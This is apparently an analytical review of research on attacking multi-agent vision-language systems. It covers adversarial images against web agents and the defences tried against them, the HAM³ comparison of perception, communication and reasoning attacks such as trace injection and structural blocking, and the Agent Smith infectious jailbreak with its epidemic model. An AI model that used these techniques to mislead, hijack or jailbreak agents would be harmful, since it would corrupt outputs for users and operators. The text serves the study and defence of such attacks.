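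If an added reviewer receives a clean photograph from a second camera, rejects 10 of the 40 bad plans and causes no new errors, *λ* falls to 0.3. A reviewer that receives the altered photograph could instead raise *λ*. Its input adds an edge with *λ* = 1, because the image comes from the part of the environment that the attacker controls. This reviewer might accept all 40 bad plans and reject 6 of the 60 good ones because it misidentifies the vehicle as a motorcycle. If the planner adopts that error each time, *λ* rises to 0.46.

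In this example, the planner's 0.4 is no longer an upper bound on the final success rate once the attacker can mislead the reviewer directly. A measured *λ* also depends on the attack researchers used, and a stronger attack could raise it. *λ* counts only outputs that serve the attacker's goal, so it excludes other errors, such as "a skateboard".

### Which attacks worked on web agents?

Wu and colleagues tested web agents in VisualWebArena, an environment with classified advertisements, online shopping and a social media site. They wrote 200 adversarial tasks in which the attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who controls only their own content. In some tasks, the attacker tried to mislead the agent about an item, such as its colour or price. In others, the attacker tried to make the agent do something its user hadn't asked for, such as adding the item to the shopping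 cart. A script checked the agent's answer or the final state of the website.

In the image attacks, the attacker altered one image within a bound of 16/256. The image took up less than 5% of the pixels on the page. The researchers used two methods:

- The captioner attack uses white-box access to a separate captioner to make it write text chosen by the attacker.
- The CLIP attack needs no access to the agent's models. It uses four public CLIP encoders to move the image's embedding towards a description of the target and away from a description of the original.

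They also tried an attack that added text to the attacker's listing and left the images alone.

| Agent | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V with a separate captioner | Captioner attack | 67% |
| GPT-4o with a separate captioner | Captioner attack | 31% |
| GPT-4o writing its own captions | CLIP attack | 19% |
| GPT-4o without captions | CLIP attack | 10% |
| GPT-4o | Added text | 40% |

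The headline figure of 67% therefore comes from an attacker who knew the captioner's parameters but not GPT-4V's. The researchers started each task on the page that contained the altered content, so all the rates are for cases where the agent sees it. They chose tasks that an existing agent could complete without an attack.

Edge weights can show why the final success rate changed. With the separate captioner, 92% of captions carried the attacker's text, and GPT-4o achieved the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks, about a third as often. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% carried the text, and the final rate was 19%, half as high. The final rate fell because fewer captions carried the attacker's text, not because GPT-4o became better at rejecting them.

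The two attacks produced different kinds of text, which complicates this comparison. The captioner attack often made the captioner write instructions to the agent, while the CLIP attack aimed at short descriptions of objects. GPT-4o may be less likely to reject a false description than an obvious instruction. The 31% is also only partly evidence about false perception, because some of those captions worked as commands delivered through an image.

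The size of the image mattered too. In a simplified test, the CLIP attack succeeded 13% of the time when the image was small relative to the screen and accompanied by text describing the original image, and 55% of the time when it was large and had no such text.

### What happens when a component checks the work?

Wu and colleagues then added two components meant to improve an agent's decisions. The first was the evaluator in a Reflexion agent, which in this study also wrote the lesson for the next attempt. The agent had at most two attempts. The second was the value function in a tree-search agent, which scores possible actions so that the agent can choose the best.

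The attack on a component was a false caption from the attacked captioner, and an unattacked component received a clean caption. All the agents used GPT-4o.

| Added component | Policy model attacked, nothing added | Added component clean | Both attacked | Only the added component attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 31% | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 31% | 26% | 38% | 8% |

A clean evaluator reduced attack success from 31% to 25%, a relative fall of about 19%, though the paper's introduction gives 23%. Attacking the evaluator raised success from 31% to 36%, a relative increase of about 16%, and attacking the value function raised it by about 23%. The abstract reports increases of 15% and 20%, which roughly fits, but the introduction attributes the 20% increase to the evaluator. The rise from 31% to 36% is only 10 of 200 tasks, so some of it could be chance.

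The edges show that an attacked evaluator did most of its extra damage through the agent's second attempts. The agent's first attempts served the attacker 31% of the time. A clean evaluator reduced this to 18%, and second attempts added 7 percentage points, for a final rate of 25%. An attacked evaluator still rejected about a third of the harmful first attempts, reducing the rate to 21%, but second attempts then added 15 points, for a final rate of 36%. Second attempts did more harm in this case because the evaluator had rejected more of the legitimate first attempts and sometimes written lessons that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal.

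### Did simple defences work?

Wu and colleagues tried several defences on the agent with GPT-4o and a separate captioner. Telling the model to trust the images over the text and to ignore injected instructions did not help, and neither did telling it to stop whenever it noticed a conflict. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text reduced the attack success rate from 31% to 27.5%.

A consistency check worked much better. GPT-4o captioned each image on the page separately, and its caption replaced the existing text if the two disagreed. This reduced the captioner attack's success rate to nearly zero, but it requires many more calls to the model, since 70% of the web pages had more than 10 images.

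The check also relies on GPT-4o reading the image correctly. The CLIP attack had made 38% of GPT-4o's own captions adversarial, so Wu and colleagues reuse that *λ* to conclude that a determined attacker could succeed at most 38% of the time. They calculated this bound without testing the combination. The bound covers only errors that pass through the captions, so it might not hold if the policy model can also misread the altered image in the screenshot.

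### Do the results hold for newer systems?

ARE's experiments used a single agent with several components, and the models all date from 2024 or earlier. The method extends to several agents, since a message between agents is also an output that crosses an edge, but the percentages may be different for multi-agent systems or newer models.

No study appears to have measured *λ* again on newer models. The closest follow-up is *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested Wu and colleagues' image attack on other web agents. It counted an attack as successful only if the attack changed what the browser did. Neither this attack nor another earlier one had an average success rate above 17.4%.

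Those low rates reflected weak attacks. Han and colleagues built an attack that accounts for changes in page layout and targets the part of the model's output that controls the browser. Its success rate averaged 91.9% across 2,250 tasks, but building it required white-box access to the agent's code and model. The researchers don't separate the result into edge weights, so it doesn't show whether newer components block more or less of what reaches them.

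*ANGLER* (2026) also applies the VisualWebArena design to newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5. It measures final attack success, success on ordinary tasks, and how often the agent engages with the attacker's call to action.

*Building Trustworthy Graph-Agentic RAG for Social Good* (2026) proposes recording four things that *λ* does not measure: whether the system detects an error where it starts, how many interfaces the error crosses before detection, how often the system contains it, and how much of the affected memory and output people can later correct. A false caption that the planner rejects in one session might remain in shared memory and mislead it in a later one, and Chu found no benchmark in the surveyed literature that tests threats lasting across sessions.

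### Common exposure and transmission

Two agents can give the same wrong answer because both saw an altered input or because one passed the error to the other. If the captioner and the reviewer both see the altered photograph and both report a motorcycle, the reviewer might have made the mistake without seeing the caption.

The difference affects which defence will help. Checking the captioner's messages can stop transmission, but it won't correct a reviewer's own misreading of the photograph. Correcting that requires a different photograph or a model that the perturbation doesn't fool.

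Many visual systems mix the two routes. In *iMAD* (2025), models debate the answer to a question about an image, and every debater receives both the image and a transcript of the debate. If an attacker altered that image, a debater could change its answer because of either the image or the transcript. Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack on the self-captioning agent has the same problem, because GPT-4o received the altered image once for captioning and again in the screenshot. Since 10% of attacks succeeded without any captions, as much as half of the 19% might have succeeded without them.

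An attack can make the final answer wrong without changing any honest agent's answer. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debates between text-only agents. When three of the five agents colluded, the final answer changed from correct to wrong on 28.30% of the tasks that the system had answered correctly without an attack. Only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with a correct answer switched to a wrong one. With two honest agents per debate, those switches could have affected roughly 6.5% of tasks at most, so the colluding agents must have caused most of the wrong answers without persuading an honest agent.

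*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) uses a success rate that comes closer to measuring transmission. It considers only questions that every honest agent answers correctly at the end of a debate without an attacker. The rate is the number of honest agents that begin the attacked debate with the right answer and finish with a wrong one, divided by the number of all honest agents. In a visual system, this count would exclude agents misled by an altered image before reading any messages. But the denominator would still include them, so if the image fooled most agents at the start, the rate would look low even if messages easily swayed the rest.

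### Replacing the message

An experiment can separate common exposure from transmission by controlling images and messages independently. Suppose the car park's reviewer also receives the photograph. The test would have three runs:

1. Give every agent the clean photograph and save the captioner's message.
2. Alter only the captioner's photograph and keep the others clean. Common exposure can't explain any new errors by the other agents.
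3. Repeat the second run, but replace the captioner's false message with the saved one and run all the later agents again. If the errors disappear, the message carried them.

The third run is useful because the captioner might influence other agents through something other than its message, such as a confidence score in shared memory. The experimenters must replace every copy of the caption and rerun the planner. If they change only the copy that goes to the root agent, the old plan will still mention a motorcycle.

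A fourth run, in which the reviewer gets an altered photograph and a clean caption, would measure the photograph's direct effect. A fifth would give it an altered photograph and a false caption. The reviewer's error rates might look like this:

| Reviewer's photograph | Clean caption | False caption |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 35% |
| Altered | 25% | 70% |

In this invented example, the false caption adds 30 percentage points by itself and the altered photograph adds 20. Together they add 65, which is 15 more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra errors could arise because the caption and the photograph seem to confirm each other.

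The replacement message should differ from the false one as little as possible. Ideally, the only change is from "motorcycle" to "bicycle". *CausalFlow* (2026), which finds the causes of agents' failures by replacing single steps, also prefers the smallest edit that turns a failure into a success. Experimenters should also deliver both messages in the same way. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that models adopted a false report in 85% of trials when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, but in 46% when the same text arrived as a message from a peer.

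### Has anyone run this test?

No multi-agent VLM study appears to have run the full test. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) uses part of the design. Its attacks enter through one agent that reads the outside environment, sometimes through visual elements. Researchers have come closer to the full test with single models and with text.

*AgentSentry* (2026) runs the four combinations for a single agent. It pairs either the user's original request or a masked version with either a tool's raw output or a cleaned version, then compares the agent's actions. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) applies similar logic inside a VLM. It transfers the internal states for an edited region from one image's run to another's. In three models, this changed the verdict but did not fully reproduce the effect of changing the image. For groups of agents, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*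 (2026) describes a method that fixes the history up to one agent's decision, substitutes a different message and measures the effect on the task.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) is the closest match for messages between agents, although it involved no attacker. Zhu ran the earlier agents once and saved their work, then gave the last agent the real message, no message, or a neutral placebo in the same format. The last agent chose one action, and Zhu measured how often that action broke a policy, for example by skipping a required approval. In teams of four, the action broke a policy in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with the placebo and 1.0% with no message.

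Replacing a message is a better way to measure its effect than removing it. Without the message, the last agent broke fewer policies, but its success on tasks where acting was safe also fell, from 96.5% to 55.9%. In a follow-up, the last agent broke the policy in 218 of 219 cases when the message advised acting immediately, compared with 21 of 219 when Zhu replaced that advice with neutral text.

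Researchers need to repeat each run because an agent's action can change even when the prompt stays the same. This happened in 7.3% of cases in the follow-up, and Wang and Mannby found disagreement in 13.0% of their repeated pairs.

Wang and Mannby studied transmission on its own in a chain of three text agents. An attacker tried to mislead a worker, which then reported to an aggregator that saw neither the attack nor the original source. When the attack had fooled the worker, the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of 757 trials. With honest workers, it made no errors in 780 trials. The pattern held for five aggregators, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is hardly surprising, because the aggregator had no other evidence.

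They also tracked whether one model's reports to another omitted a warning. In Claude Code, a programming agent, a strong model that read a forged record directly detected the missing provenance in all 180 trials and accepted the false claim once. When a weaker model read the record and reported back, only 96 of the 180 reports mentioned the missing provenance, and the strong model accepted the claim 75 times. It did so in 21 of the 96 cases with a warning and 54 of the 84 without one. Missing warnings may therefore explain much of the increase, but the researchers didn't randomly assign which reports contained a warning. With another kind of forgery, a missing warning did not predict errors.

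When Wang and Mannby gave the aggregators in the three-agent chain the original source, errors fell to zero in 780 trials, even though the workers were still misled. A root agent in the car park might not benefit in the same way. The aggregators' source was genuine, but the photograph may be altered, so showing it to the root agent could expose that agent to the attack directly, replacing transmission with common exposure.

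## Which layer does the most damage when attacked?

Attacks on reasoning usually did the most damage in what appears to be the only experiment comparing attacks on perception, communication and reasoning in the same multi-agent vision-language system. In the most vulnerable setup, a reasoning attack called trace injection succeeded on 78.3% of the questions the system could otherwise answer, compared with 65.0% for the best communication attack and 60.8% for the best perception attack. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the experiment to test HAM³, conclude that reasoning is the most fragile layer. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, mainly because the attacks require very different kinds of access to the system and succeed in different ways.

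### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,984 image-question pairs from GQA, a public dataset about the objects in photographs and how they relate to each other. The pairs covered ten categories, such as sports, food and transportation.

A master agent planned each task and passed parts of it to six sub-agents, which specialised in image understanding, human attributes, object detection, image conversion, segmentation (marking out the exact area of an object) and coding. Between them, the sub-agents had 13 tools, including ones for captioning, text recognition and depth estimation. In each run, every agent used the same reasoning method: ReAct, Plan-and-Solve or Reflexion. The researchers tried each method with five models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, GLM-4V-Plus, o1-mini and GPT-4o) and ran ten attacks on each of the 15 combinations.

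GPT-4o wrote the text for the attacks, and an image-editing model called Nano Banana altered the pictures with semantic edits rather than tightly bounded perturbations.

The study uses four measures:

- The task success rate is |*S*|/*N*, where *N* is the number of questions and *S* is the set that the system answers correctly without an attack.
- The attack success rate is |*A*|/|*S*|, where *A* is the part of *S* on which the attack succeeds.
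- The hallucination error rate is |*H*|/*N*, where *H* is the set of questions that the system gets wrong because of its own hallucinations.
- Cross-modal consistency is the average of cos(*f*ᵥ(*v*ᵢ), *f*ₜ(*t*ᵢ)), where *v*ᵢ is an altered image, *t*ᵢ is the text that goes with it, and *f*ᵥ and *f*ₜ are CLIP's image and text encoders. A high score means that the image and the text fit each other.

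The last measure rose from 15.8% without an attack to 17.7% for visual injection and 20.4% for joint injection. Its formula contains only the inputs, so it can't measure whether the agents agree. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless attribute the rise under visual injection to greater agreement, saying that the altered image steers the agents' attention to the same area. The joint attack also rewrites the question to suit the edited picture, which would raise the score whatever the agents did.

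### What the attacks achieved

The table shows attack success rates in three of the 15 settings. The last column is the plain average over all 15, calculated from the published rates.

| Attack | Layer | ReAct, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Plan-and-Solve, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ReAct, GPT-4o | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual injection | Perception | 57.7% | 46.8% | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| Textual injection | Perception | 55.2% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 43.8% |
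| Joint injection | Perception | 60.8% | 59.8% | 43.2% | 47.6% |
| Agent spoofing | Communication | 60.7% | 53.3% | 41.8% | 45.4% |
| Structural blocking | Communication | 65.0% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 52.2% |
| Shared-memory pollution | Communication | 55.2% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 47.3% |
| Shared-context injection | Communication | 62.2% | 56.2% | 44.7% | 47.4% |
| Tool spoofing | Reasoning | 76.7% | 69.5% | 64.2% | 60.5% |
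| Role manipulation | Reasoning | 65.5% | 60.2% | 39.7% | 48.9% |
| Trace injection | Reasoning | 78.3% | 69.2% | 65.0% | 61.5% |

The reasoning layer's lead comes from two of its three attacks, trace injection and tool spoofing, which differed by at most 3 points in every setting. The third, role manipulation, was less effective against GPT-4o with ReAct than all four communication attacks and two of the three perception attacks.

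The ranking of the layers therefore depends on how HAM³ classifies a single attack, tool spoofing. Many of the tools are perception tools, so tool spoofing could also count as a perception attack. If it did, the best perception attack and the best reasoning attack would perform almost equally well everywhere.

Zhou and colleagues also report how many questions the system still answered correctly under attack, with one figure per layer for each reasoning method.

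| Method | No attack | Perception attacked | Communication attacked | Reasoning attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 58.99% | 29.45% | 27.58% | 23.55% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 60.88% | 34.59% | 31.99% | 27.58% |
| Reflexion | 61.35% | 33.18% | 31.43% | 30.64% |

By this measure, the layers look much more alike. Under ReAct, attacks on any layer cut task success by at least half. Under Reflexion, attacking reasoning instead of perception lowered task success by only 2.5 more percentage points.

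The two tables are roughly consistent. If attacks never turn a wrong answer into a right one, task success under attack should equal the clean rate multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. Under ReAct, the perception attacks succeeded 49.5% of the time on average, so task success should be 58.99% × 0.505, or 29.8%. The reported figure is 29.45%. For reasoning attacks, the expected figure is 20.8% and the reported figure is 23.55%.

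### Do the claims match the numbers?

Zhou and colleagues report the highest success rate for reasoning attacks in 13 of the 15 settings in their table, although they write that these attacks lead in all settings. Trace injection comes first in ten settings and tool spoofing in three. Structural blocking leads in the other two, which are Plan-and-Solve with each of the Qwen models.

Some of the gaps stated in the text are also wrong. The text puts blocking's 71.8% about 28 points above shared-context injection and 15 above shared-memory pollution under the same conditions, but the table shows gaps of 15.6 and 9.3 points. The text also understates joint injection's lead over visual injection with ReAct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, giving 2.3 points where the table has 3.1. None of these errors changes the overall order of the attacks.

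The gap between the two Qwen models is strangely consistent. The larger model's attack success rate is 5.1 or 5.2 points below the smaller one's in all 30 comparisons. The paper doesn't give the number of cases behind each rate, but all 150 rates fit fractions of 600, which would make each of these 30 gaps exactly 31 cases. A rate based on 600 cases has a sampling error of about 4 points either way, so separate measurements should produce gaps that vary by several points. In a second table, which gives one rate per layer after excluding hallucinations, the gap is also consistent, at 1.6 or 1.7 points.

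The paper doesn't explain this, and the figures for the larger Qwen model can't count as independent evidence until someone does. Without those figures, reasoning attacks do the most damage in 11 of 12 settings, so the main finding still holds, but only one setting still supports the case for blocking.

Textual injection and shared-memory pollution also have identical success rates under ReAct for four of the five models, although one alters the user's question and the other alters the agents' memory. These matches seem more likely to come from a copying error than from chance.

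The hallucination figures are also hard to use. The rate was about 8% with the smaller Qwen model and about 4% with GPT-4o, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided that a wrong answer under attack came from hallucination. Excluding those failures should lower the attack success rates, but for GPT-4o with ReAct, the average across the three perception attacks rises from 41.1% in the main results to 42.0% after the exclusion.

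Which method is most robust depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues call Reflexion the most robust, and this holds for the smaller Qwen model. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded less often against Plan-and-Solve at all three layers once hallucinations were excluded. Zhou and colleagues also report that o1-mini and GPT-4o resist attacks better than the other models at every layer, though under Reflexion, seven of the ten attacks worked better on GPT-4o than on o1-mini.

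### What counts as a successful attack?

A wrong answer, a refusal and an endless loop are different kinds of harm, and the HAM³ attacks aim at different ones.

Trace injection usually inserts reasoning that claims a tool is broken, that answering would be unsafe, or that the context contradicts itself, rather than a false description of the image. In the car park, a comparable attack would make the planner conclude that the detector had failed, rather than that the bicycle was a motorcycle. An agent that believed such a claim might refuse to answer or stop using the tools it needs. The 78.3% is therefore poor evidence of how often a false perception would survive if it reached an agent's reasoning.

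Structural blocking is meant to prevent the system from giving any answer. The attacker edits the master agent's instructions so that it never finishes, and makes two sub-agents keep sending the work back. Users would notice getting no answer, whereas they might believe a false one. The attack failed on 35% of questions with ReAct and the smaller Qwen model, which is surprising given how directly it interferes with the master agent.

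Joint injection has the opposite problem, because the attack can count as successful even when the system answers the altered question correctly, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of the elephant and the brown horse. Joint injection outperformed the other two perception attacks in 13 of 15 settings, but some of that lead may come from changing the question rather than misleading the system.

Other benchmarks make these differences more explicit. *TAMAS* (2025), which tests text-based multi-agent systems, defines success separately for each type of attack. An injected instruction succeeds if an agent makes a malicious tool call, and an attack in which an agent sends false results succeeds if the task fails. *PACE* (2026) keeps each benchmark's own measure instead of pooling them into one attack success rate.

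The choice of measure can affect results more than the choice of attack. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents with forged alerts and other deceptive elements on their screens. On desktop tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet tried to click the attacker's target in 42.58% of cases. The figure rose to 78.95% when the researchers also counted cases in which the model accepted the attacker's aim, abandoned its task or produced unusable output. The 36-point difference is about twice the gap between trace injection and joint injection in HAM³'s most vulnerable setting.

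### Do perception errors stay local?

Zhou and colleagues argue that perception attacks do less damage because they mainly affect local understanding, which other agents can correct. To see how errors spread, they sorted the failures into three types. A local error involves a single agent. In a systemic error, several agents give the same wrong output or wrong outputs that are consistent with each other. The few remaining failures were irregular.

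| Layer attacked | Systemic errors | Local errors |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 58.8% | 40.9% |
| Communication | 49.8% | 48.6% |
| Reasoning | 58.4% | 41.2% |

Perception attacks had the highest share of systemic errors, though the share for reasoning attacks was nearly the same. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the effects of perception attacks stay local. Both could be true if other agents corrected many local errors before they caused a failure, since the table includes only failures. But the researchers don't report how often agents corrected errors, so there is no direct evidence of this.

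The figures don't show that errors spread from one agent to another. Several sub-agents had tools that read images, so an edited photograph could mislead more than one of them directly. In that case, the results in the table would look the same as if one agent had misled the rest.

The same problem affects some attacks on the other layers. Shared-context injection and trace injection can both give several agents similar false text, so the agents may make similar mistakes even if they ignore each other. Yet communication attacks had the lowest share of systemic errors, which is odd because two of them deliberately target several agents with the same material. The share may be low partly because a blocked system produces fewer answers that could agree.

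Zhou and colleagues don't report what share of the system's failures are systemic when nobody is attacking, which would help put the 58.8% figure under attack in context. The master agent relies on its sub-agents, so it may often repeat their errors even without an attack. If 55% of normal failures were systemic, a figure of 58.8% under attack would mean very little.

### Why access matters to the ranking

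The experiment gives every attacker the access their attack needs, so it compares someone who can upload a picture with someone who can rewrite an agent's reasoning. The second attacker's higher success rate doesn't mean that developers should expect the most harm from attacks on reasoning.

An attack's overall chance of success is the chance that the attacker gains the necessary access multiplied by the success rate once they have it. With ReAct and the smaller Qwen model, that success rate is 0.577 for visual injection and 0.783 for trace injection. Trace injection is therefore the greater danger only if attackers can write to a trace more than about 74% as often as they can supply an image (0.577/0.783 = 0.737). With GPT-4o, the threshold is 64%. If a service accepts photographs from strangers and keeps its agents' traces on its own servers, attackers probably gain trace access far less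 often than either threshold requires.

It is fairer to compare attacks that need similar access. Role manipulation, shared-context injection and structural blocking can all work by editing agents' prompts, and their average success rates were 48.9%, 47.4% and 52.2%, respectively. Role manipulation, the only one of the three that HAM³ assigns to the reasoning layer, came second. There is therefore no sign that attacking reasoning works better than attacking communication when attackers can edit prompts.

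This comparison is imperfect too, since blocking and shared-context injection affect several agents, while role manipulation may affect only one. Trace injection and tool spoofing also act close to the point where an agent decides what to do. An altered image has to get past a perception tool, a sub-agent's report and the master agent's judgement, any of which could correct the error. Trace injection may do more damage because it skips some of these steps, regardless of whether reasoning itself is easier to attack.

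*AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks inside multi-agent systems, maps its six families of attacks to the capabilities an attacker needs. Reporting HAM³'s results this way would let developers look up the worst attack available to a user, a tool supplier or an insider. *AgentLeak* can't confirm HAM³'s ranking of the layers, because it reports success rates for only four families, and none of the four attacks reasoning. Few studies could confirm it, since reasoning is rarely tested as an entry point. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), 56.8% of the attacks that researchers have evaluated enter through the user's query or the system prompt, and the least studied entry point is an agent's own reasoning when the system feeds it back as input.

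### Do the results hold elsewhere?

Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on EvoChart-QA, a set of questions about charts. They used GPT-4o, 60 randomly chosen cases and six of the ten attacks.

| Attack | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual injection | 51.7% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Joint injection | 48.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Structural blocking | 48.3% | 45.0% | 38.3% |
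| Shared-memory pollution | 43.3% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| Tool spoofing | 53.3% | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Trace injection | 58.3% | 53.3% | 50.0% |

Trace injection did the most damage under all three methods, as it had with GPT-4o on the photographs. But with 60 cases, each rate has a sampling error of about 12 points either way. Trace injection's lead over visual injection is four cases under ReAct and a more convincing ten under each of the other methods. Its lead over tool spoofing is one to three cases, which could easily be chance. The test also leaves out role manipulation, the weakest of the reasoning attacks on the photographs.

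HAM³ appears to have no independent replication or published reply. The nearest comparison for multi-agent systems is *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026). It tested six text-only systems with 1,356 cases, in which one agent was malicious or the attacker had altered its inputs or messages. The most effective point of attack depended on the attacker's goal. Altered inputs usually worked best for hijacking the system or stealing information, while a malicious agent profile often worked better for disrupting the task. Altering messages in transit nearly always succeeded at disruption but failed at stealing information.

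*ACIArena* has no separate category for attacks on reasoning, so it can't confirm or refute the HAM³ ranking. But it covers three attacker goals, while HAM³ tests only whether the system fails to answer a question, so a single ranking of layers may not hold for every attacker. In *ACIArena*, GPT-4o-mini resisted attacks better than the larger GPT-4o for all three goals, which complicates the claim that stronger models are safer.

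All five models in HAM³ date from 2025 or earlier, but injected reasoning still works on some newer ones. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports success rates of up to 50% against recent open models when the injected text imitated the target's own reasoning style, while similar ordinary prompt injections never succeeded.

Newer models are also vulnerable to attackers who control only what an agent sees. In *MMA-SafetyBench*, the attacker could not change the user's request, the system prompt or the tools. Attack success rates ranged from 14.35% to 87.96% across nine models and five kinds of task. GPT-5 tried to click the attacker's target in 75.12% of desktop cases, close to trace injection's best result in HAM³. Some of the prompts told agents to deal with pop-up messages on their own, which may have made the attacks easier. GPT-5's rate on desktop tasks was still 66.99% with more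 neutral prompts that also told agents to treat what they saw as evidence rather than instructions.

These figures aren't directly comparable with HAM³'s, because Wang and colleagues tested single agents on different tasks and didn't check whether a click caused any harm. They do show that a perception attack with no access to the system's internals can exceed joint injection's 60.8% success rate.

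## Can one image spread through a whole population of agents?

One image can spread through most of a simulated population of agents. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) put an altered image into the memory of one of 256 agents and let the agents chat in random pairs. By the sixteenth round, about 90% of the agents were writing a harmful sentence that the attacker had chosen.

Gu and colleagues call this an infectious jailbreak. A jailbreak makes a model produce output that its developer trained it to refuse, and an infectious one then spreads without further help from the attacker. *Cowpox* (2025), which studies a defence, describes Gu and colleagues' attack as the first of its kind on VLM systems. The attack works only if agents keep images and pass them on. In the car park system, the planner, reviewer and root agent receive only text, so the photograph would not spread beyond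 the captioner and the detector.

### How the agents pass the image on

Each simulated agent has a VLM, a record of its last few chats, an album of up to ten images and a fictional character, such as a snooty frog who likes nature. In every round, the simulation splits the agents at random into questioners and answerers and pairs them off. A chat has four steps:

1. The questioner writes a plan that describes which image it wants to discuss.
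2. A retrieval module uses CLIP to find the image in the questioner's album that best fits the plan.
3. The questioner asks something about this image and sends the image and the question to the answerer.
4. The answerer replies and saves the image in its own album. If the album is full, the oldest image drops out.

The attacker's image has to meet three conditions for any pair of agents. The retrieval module must pick it whatever the plan says, it must make the questioner write the harmful sentence as its question, and it must make the answerer write the sentence as its answer. Gu and colleagues therefore chose the pixels to minimise

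*λ*₁*L*(retrieval) + *λ*₂*L*(question) + *λ*₃*L*(answer).

The retrieval term falls as the image's embedding moves closer to those of the agents' plans. The other two terms fall as the VLM becomes more likely to write the sentence in each role. The researchers averaged all three over 512 chats from a separate simulation so that the image would also work in new chats. The method required white-box access to both the VLM and CLIP.

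Retrieval alone is enough to spread the image from album to album. The other two conditions determine whether the image then causes harm.

Each new victim looks at the altered image itself, unlike a planner misled by a false caption. Gu and colleagues used ordinary questions in the answer term, so the image should work even if the questioner asks something harmless. A filter that removed harmful questions but let the image through would probably not protect the answerer.

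### The epidemic equation

Gu and colleagues model the spread in the same way as an infectious disease. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image at the start of a round. Three constants describe what happens next:

- *α* is the chance that a carrier shows the harmful behaviour.
- *β* is the chance that a questioner with the image passes it to an answerer without it.
- *γ* is the chance that a carrier loses the image during a round.

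In a random pair, the questioner has the image and the answerer doesn't with probability *c*(1 − *c*). A population of *N* agents has *N*/2 pairs, so a round produces *βc*(1 − *c*)*N*/2 new carriers on average, while *γcN* existing carriers lose the image. Dividing by *N* gives the change in the share of carriers:

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₜ + *βc*ₜ(1 − *c*ₜ)/2 − *γc*ₜ.

If time runs continuously instead of in rounds, this becomes

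d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*.

The infection ratio, *p* = *αc*, is the share of agents that both carry the image and show the behaviour.

When carriers are rare, 1 − *c* is close to 1, so *c* grows at a rate of about *β*/2 − *γ*. If *β* is greater than 2*γ*, the image spreads exponentially at first, and the share of carriers then levels off at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. If *β* ≤ 2*γ*, the share falls to zero however many agents carry the image at the start. The factor of 2 appears because a carrier can pass the image on only when it is the questioner, which is half of all rounds. For example, with *α* = 0.95, *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.1, 75% of agents end up as carriers and about 71% show the behaviour.

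An album with room for only one image would put the system at the threshold. A carrier would pass the image on whenever it asked a question and lose it whenever a non-carrier asked it one. Early in an outbreak, each would happen in about half of all rounds, so *β* = 1 and *γ* = 1/2.

### Does the equation match the simulation?

Suppose the image always spreads and no agent ever loses it, so that *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0. With one carrier among 256 agents, *c*₀ = 1/256, and the solution is

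*c*(*t*) = *c*₀ / (*c*₀ + (1 − *c*₀)*e*^(−*t*/2)).

Setting *c*(*t*) to 0.9 gives *t* = 2 ln(9 × 255), or about 15.5 rounds.

Gu and colleagues measured the infection ratio in two ways. The cumulative ratio is the share of agents that have written the harmful sentence at least once, and the current ratio is the share that write it in the present round. They also compared low-diversity chats, which are short and similar, with high-diversity chats, in which the agents play their characters and write at greater length. The attacker either changed every pixel by a bounded amount or recoloured only a thin border around the image, with no limit on the colours. The table shows the average round in which each ratio first reached 90%.

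| Alteration | Low diversity, cumulative | Low diversity, current | High diversity, cumulative | High diversity, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, 6 pixels wide | 15.0 | 16.0 | 16.8 | 19.0 |
| Border, 8 pixels wide | 15.0 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| All pixels, 8/255 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 16.6 | 18.0 |
| All pixels, 16/255 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 16.6 | 17.6 |

The low-diversity results are very close to 15.5, but this is partly luck. The agents chat in whole rounds, and the round-by-round equation takes 17 rounds to reach 90%, so the image spread slightly faster in the simulation than the fastest average the equation allows. If the only agent with the image happens to be the questioner repeatedly in the first few rounds, that is enough to explain the difference.

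The low-diversity cumulative ratios at rounds 8, 16 and 24 are also identical across all four alterations. The researchers may have reused the same random pairings for each alteration. If so, the close match is based on a single sequence of chats.

More varied conversation delayed the spread by one to three rounds, but the current infection ratio still reached about 98% or more in every setting by round 24.

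### Smaller albums, compression and mixed populations

The image spread more slowly when albums were small, because new images push old ones out. With high-diversity chats and a bound of 8/255, the current ratio at round 16 was about 85% with ten-image albums, 72% with four-image albums and 44% with two-image albums. But even with two-image albums, the ratio reached 90% by about round 24.

The equation would not predict this if *γ* were constant. An agent receives a new image in about half of all rounds, so it would replace both images in a two-image album roughly every four rounds. That would make *γ* about 1/4, and the share of carriers should level off near 50%. Most likely, *γ* falls as the image spreads. Once most agents carry the image, most incoming images are copies of it, so a carrier rarely loses it.

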